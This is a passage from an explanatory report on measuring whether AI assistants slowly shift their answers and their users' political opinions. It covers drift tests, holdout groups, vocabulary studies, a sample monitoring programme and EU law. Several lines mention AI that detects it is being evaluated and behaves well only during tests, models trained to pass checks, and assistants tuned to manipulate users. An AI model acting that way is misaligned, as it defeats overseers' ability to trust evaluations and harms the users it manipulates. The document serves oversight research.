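Several models' answers shifted abruptly and stayed different. One shift, in early October, coincided with an announced update to GPT-4o. Another, on 3 September, affected models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Cen and colleagues could not explain it. Two rival companies are unlikely to have changed their models on the same day, so the cause may have been the researchers' own software. The researchers also switched to a different Perplexity model around that date.

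Cen and colleagues measured how far each answer was from the model's average answer over the whole period. This works well for sudden changes but is confusing for slow ones. If a model drifted steadily from July to November, its answers would seem to approach the average until September and then move away. Measuring the distance from the first answers would be clearer.

*RADE* (2026), a framework for managing AI systems after release, instead measures drift between consecutive versions. It counts the requests that two versions handle differently, such as when one answers and the other refuses. This helps show what an update did, but it limits only the speed of change. If each update made an assistant one point more hostile to rent control on a 100-point scale, and the test could detect a difference of three points, every version would pass, although the fourth would fail a comparison with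 the first. RADE recommends keeping a permanent set of test requests, which an overseer could use for both comparisons.

The test also needs a known precision. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, began by comparing two sets of answers from the same unchanged model. The true difference was zero, so any measured difference was noise. With 30 questions, each in six phrasings, the smallest drift the test could reliably detect was about 3 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model and the behaviour. Most of the noise came from variation in the models' answers and little from the AI that scored them, so adding questions would help more than improving the scorer.

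Kaplan then trained a model on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful. On questions about whether it would seek more power or resources than its task needed, the model drifted by only 1.2 points when it reasoned before answering, but by 30 points when reasoning was switched off. An overseer should therefore test with reasoning both on and off. In an earlier trial, the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour did not change even though two of them had clearly shifted, which is another reason to score each one separately.

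A test that ranks models by their politics may be too imprecise to track changes in one model. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scores models from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal) in 20 role-played scenarios. Claude scored about 25, with a standard deviation of about 13. If that figure describes variation between independent scenarios, two versions would have to differ by about 11 points for the test to detect the difference 80% of the time. Using the same scenarios for both versions would make smaller differences detectable if their scores rise and fall together across scenarios. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) reviews evidence that a model's measured politics depend on how researchers phrase their questions, which is a reason to use many phrasings and keep them the same in every test.

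Even a perfect comparison with the first version would miss a slant that was there from the start, so monitoring the answers can't replace monitoring people.

### Comparing groups of users

Google has dealt with a similar problem in advertising. Showing more ads raises its income immediately, but people who see many poor ones may gradually learn to ignore them. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) call this ads blindness in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. They use "ads sightedness" for the opposite effect, when good experiences make people more willing to click. A short experiment mostly measures how people react to the ads in front of them rather than what they learn over several months.

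Google separated the two with comparison groups. In one design, one group saw more ads than another for a long period, and then both saw the same ads. If the first group still clicked less, its members must have learned to, because the ads no longer differed. A second design compared people who had seen the extra ads every day with a fresh group that saw them for only one day. Both groups saw the same kind of page, so Google could measure the learning while the experiment was still running.

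The slow effect was large enough that these studies led Google to halve the number of search ads it showed on mobile phones, according to *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015).

Both designs would work for AI assistants. Researchers could give one group an assistant with a suspected slant and another group a balanced one for six months, then give everyone the balanced one. Surveys one and two months later would show how much of any difference in opinion lasted and whether it was fading more slowly over time. These measurements are missing so far, and they would help show whether small influences add up.

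A holdout group is a set of people kept away from a system so that researchers can compare them with its users. Facebook runs thousands of experiments a day, and Collis and colleagues explain in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that it keeps a holdout group to measure the combined long-term effect of many changes. They used this group to study the effect of ads over nine years. An AI company that tests each update separately would need a similar group to measure the combined effect of a year of updates.

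People's past writing can also serve as a baseline. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) compares the political slant of people's online posts with each author's own average in the three months before ChatGPT's release. This method doesn't require a survey or rely on people's memories. But many things besides ChatGPT changed after November 2022, so comparing people with their past selves gives weaker evidence of a cause than comparing them with a randomly chosen holdout group.

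### Changes in public language

AI can also influence people who never use it, through what they read and hear. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to measure how far AI's writing has spread, based on studies of excess deaths. Those studies compare the number of deaths during a pandemic with the number expected without it.

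They took 14.4 million summaries of biomedical papers, published from 2010 to mid-2024, and calculated the share that contained each word. From the figures for 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much effect, they projected the share they would expect in 2024. The excess is

δ = p − q

where p is the actual share and q is the expected one. "Delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected. "Potential" was already common, but its share was 4.5 percentage points too high. If writers working without AI had kept to the earlier trend, AI must have helped with at least 4.5% of the summaries.

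Kobak and colleagues got a higher minimum by counting summaries that contained any word from a group. A group of 222 fairly rare words gave 11.1%, and a separate group of ten common words gave 11.0%. They concluded that authors had used AI on at least 10% of the 2024 summaries, or about 150,000 papers a year. The minimum was about 20% in computational fields, 4% or less in some English-speaking countries, and 38% for computation papers from China. Some of these gaps may exist only because native speakers are better at removing the telltale words.

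The method depends on the projection, but the rise was far outside normal variation. From 2013 to 2019, no word exceeded its expected share by more than one percentage point. The Covid pandemic also caused large jumps, but almost all were in words about the pandemic itself, such as "respiratory", while the words that rose in 2024 mostly concerned style. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) has since applied the method to Korean.

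The same kind of change has appeared in speech. For *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024), Yakura and colleagues analysed more than a million hours of recordings and found that people used ChatGPT's favoured words more often after its release. They interpret this as a sign that people pick up a chatbot's vocabulary and use it spontaneously. But speakers can also read from AI-written scripts, so recordings of unscripted conversation are the best evidence of spontaneous use.

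If people start using these words themselves, the words become less useful for estimating how many texts AI has edited. A summary containing "delves" might come from an author who used no AI but had read many AI-edited papers. The minimum that Kobak and colleagues calculated is therefore most reliable soon after a new system appears.

Neither study measured opinions, and somebody can start saying "delve" without changing her mind about anything. A monitor could instead count how often newspaper articles claim that rent control reduces building, but an argument's popularity also depends heavily on events, such as a new law or a housing shortage. Style words like "delve" are good markers of AI's reach because events give people little reason to use them.

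### Keeping the measurements comparable

All these comparisons fail if the measurement method drifts along with what it measures. The simplest protection is to seal the early records with a hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters a single character. If the monitors publish the hash in January, anyone who sees the file in December can check that it is the original. This matters because people in the choice-blindness experiments often accepted altered versions of their own answers.

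The AI model used as a judge can also drift. *MOSS* (2026) describes a system for monitoring search and recommendations that scores results with a commercial AI model. It warns that the provider may replace that model without notice, so the system records which judge scored each run and checks the scores for drift. An overseer could go further by storing a copy of an open model to use as the judge. Each batch of new answers could also include some older ones, such as answers from January, without labelling them as old, so that a change in their scores would reveal a change in the judge.

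People's standards can shift even when a survey question's wording stays the same. Survey researchers sometimes correct for this with anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary people that respondents rate on the same scale as themselves. In 2004 the political scientist Gary King and colleagues used them to compare how much say people in China and Mexico felt they had in government. The Chinese respondents rated themselves higher, but the Mexican respondents ranked higher once the researchers adjusted for each group's ratings of the vignettes.

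Suppose a user reads about Anna, who would let landlords raise rents by up to 5% a year. The table shows how the user rates her own support for rent control and Anna's, from 0 to 100.

| Date | The user's rating of herself | Her rating of Anna | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| December | 80 | 80 | 0 |

Her rating of herself has not changed, but in January she was a firmer supporter than Anna and now she is not. The method assumes that she judges Anna by the same standard as herself and understands the description in the same way both times. Inflation could make the second assumption false, as it can for any question about a fixed percentage.

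Researchers can also ask people in December to re-rate the opinion they held in January, and a sealed written record could largely keep biased memory from distorting the rating. In January, a user writes two sentences about what she would allow landlords to do. In December, she rates that text along with several by other people, without being told that she wrote it. If she rates the text 95 and her current opinion 80, she has moved 15 points by her present standard. This proposed version would need testing, since some people will recognise their own words.

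When a question has to change, for example because a law has made it obsolete, the monitors can ask the old and new versions together for a year to learn how the answers correspond.

### One programme in outline

The following programme is an illustration for one widely used assistant and ten political topics.

| What the programme follows | How often | What it is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to 140 questions per topic, each in six phrasings | Weekly, and after any detected change | The first version's sealed answers |
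| Opinions of 15,000 adults | Every three months | Randomly chosen comparison groups |
| Phrases and arguments in news, online comments and speech | Yearly | The trend before the assistant's release |

The number of questions comes from Kaplan, who estimated that detecting a five-point drift in the more variable models would take between 50 and 140 questions. Detecting slant might take more or fewer. With the model's reasoning both on and off, the programme would collect 16,800 answers a week. Cen and colleagues paid OpenAI about 0.7 cents per short answer, credits included. At that rate, a year's answers would cost about $6,000. Longer answers and scoring would add to that.

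The monitors would recruit adults from the general population and divide them at random into three groups of 5,000. One group would use the current assistant with all its updates, another would use the January version all year, and the third would be paid not to use AI assistants. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of the updates. Comparing the January group with the group that avoids assistants could reveal the effect of a slant present from the start, although the January group will also have learned true and useful things, which could explain some of the difference.

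Ten topics, four surveys and two comparisons make 80 tests a year, so testing each at the usual 5% level would produce about four false alarms a year. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year to about 5%, the monitors could raise an alarm only for differences of at least 0.041 standard deviations. If earlier opinions predict later ones well (a correlation of 0.8), a true shift of 0.05 standard deviations would trigger an alarm in about three surveys out of four. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart for each topic could track how far the assistant's answers are from those of its first version.

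An alarm should start a procedure that everyone agreed on in advance:

1. Within a day, the monitors repeat the questions and rescore January's answers to check the judge.
2. People with different political views read pairs of old and new answers without knowing which is which, and say whether the slant has changed.
3. The company gets two weeks to explain what it altered and why.
4. If the shift remains unexplained, the monitors publish it. They also give a random half of the people using the current assistant the January version instead. If the two halves' opinions then move apart, the updates are the likely cause.

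If only the opinion survey suggests a problem, the first thing to check is whether the questions put to the assistant missed something. Cen and colleagues tested models through developer APIs because the chatbots limited the number of questions and adapted to past conversations. Such a test would miss a slant that depends on a user's history, so some volunteers would have to share real conversations.

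### What an alarm does not prove

An alarm shows that something has drifted, but not what caused the drift or whether anyone did wrong. If three good new studies find that rent control reduces building, for example, an honest assistant should mention that more often, and its users should probably change their minds. The random comparison groups can show that the updates moved opinions, but people still have to judge whether the new answers are better.

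Programmes like this one could make companies too cautious. An assistant that never changed its answers would never trigger an alarm, even as those answers became out of date. The monitors could reduce this risk by publishing their reasons when they decide that a change was an improvement.

If a monitoring programme raises no alarms, that proves little about topics it doesn't cover. The assistant might also realise it is being tested. Kaplan found no sign that this affected the results but could not rule it out. Keeping some of the questions secret would make it harder for a company to train a model specifically to pass, but the monitors would then have to show that those questions are fair.

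### Who is left to compare with

More than a billion people use AI, and most others probably read text that it helped to write. People in a holdout group can stop using assistants, but they will still read newspapers and emails written with AI and talk to friends who use it. If the group picks up half of an assistant's influence this way, the measured difference between the group and users will be half the true effect, and detecting it will take four times as many people.

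Keeping people away from a change to an AI system is easier than keeping them away from AI altogether, so the programme gives one group the January version. A company could also release an update in some regions a few months before others. These comparisons cannot measure influence that all the groups share. The only baselines left for that are records from before AI became widespread.

Holdout groups have drawbacks. An old version costs money to keep running and may contain faults that the company has since fixed. People willing to give up assistants for a year are unusual. Assigning them to groups at random after recruitment makes the comparison fair, but the results may not apply to people who would have refused.

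### Privacy, misuse and trust

The programme would record in detail how thousands of people's political opinions changed and which version of an assistant changed them. A company could use this record to make its assistant more manipulative, for example by testing ten versions on the panel and keeping the one that moved opinions the way it wanted.

The monitors could reduce this danger by giving companies results only for versions already in public use, and only as averages over large groups. They could store names separately from answers and delete the link between them when the study ends. The programme needs people's opinions on ten topics but not everything they say to their assistants, so it should collect conversations only from volunteers and let them remove parts before sharing.

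Deciding who should run the monitoring is harder. The AI company has the best access and the most to lose from a bad result. A government could compel access, but many people would reasonably object to a state tracking their political views, and the government might push for assistants that favour its policies. A university group is more independent but relies on the company for old versions of the assistant and honest information about updates.

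Dividing the work among several organisations would help. One could hold the sealed records, another could run the survey, and two separate teams could analyse the results. Published hashes of the records would let outsiders check that nobody had altered the baseline. Some trust would still be necessary, but several organisations would have to collude to cheat.

### Laws and company policies in late 2026

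European law bans some forms of AI manipulation but sets a high bar. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* list four conditions, all of which must hold:

- Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system in the EU.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
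- These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- The resulting decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Parts of the guidelines fit gradual manipulation well. Nobody has to intend the manipulation, and the guidelines mention that a model may learn it from training data or human feedback. They say psychological harm may accumulate and not be apparent at first. Drawing on consumer law, they also note that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a decision. One of their examples of deception is a system that detects when it is being evaluated and behaves well only until the test is over.

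But the guidelines exclude minor influence and lawful persuasion. A user who slowly turns against rent control has probably not suffered significant harm, so the slanted assistant would most likely be legal. The ban seems more relevant to a companion chatbot that gradually makes someone dependent or encourages self-harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says that authorities should consider cumulative effects and duration when they assess harm, but describes the threshold as high and partly subjective. Anyone can complain to the authorities, but people are unlikely to complain about an influence they haven't noticed.

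The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left this ban unchanged. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendment, explains that two new prohibitions took effect on 2 December, one on non-consensual intimate images and one on child sexual abuse material. The amendment also gave the EU's AI Office powers to request information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate their systems and fine them. The Office could presumably use these powers to obtain old versions of a model or records of its updates.

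Article 40 of another EU law, the Digital Services Act, gives approved researchers the right to request data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. "Very large" means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. An assistant that doesn't count as an online platform or search engine isn't covered, even if it has as many users. Article 25 forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate people.

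Companies' policies mostly concern how people could misuse a model. Google DeepMind's safety framework includes a threshold for harmful manipulation. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), it covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. The threshold remains in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, though Google DeepMind (2026) called it exploratory that March. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to anyone else.

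OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from the risks tracked by its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and said it would deal with persuasion through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. A threshold for powerful manipulation would probably miss a faint slant anyway, because a model could stay far below it in every conversation and still lean the same way for years.
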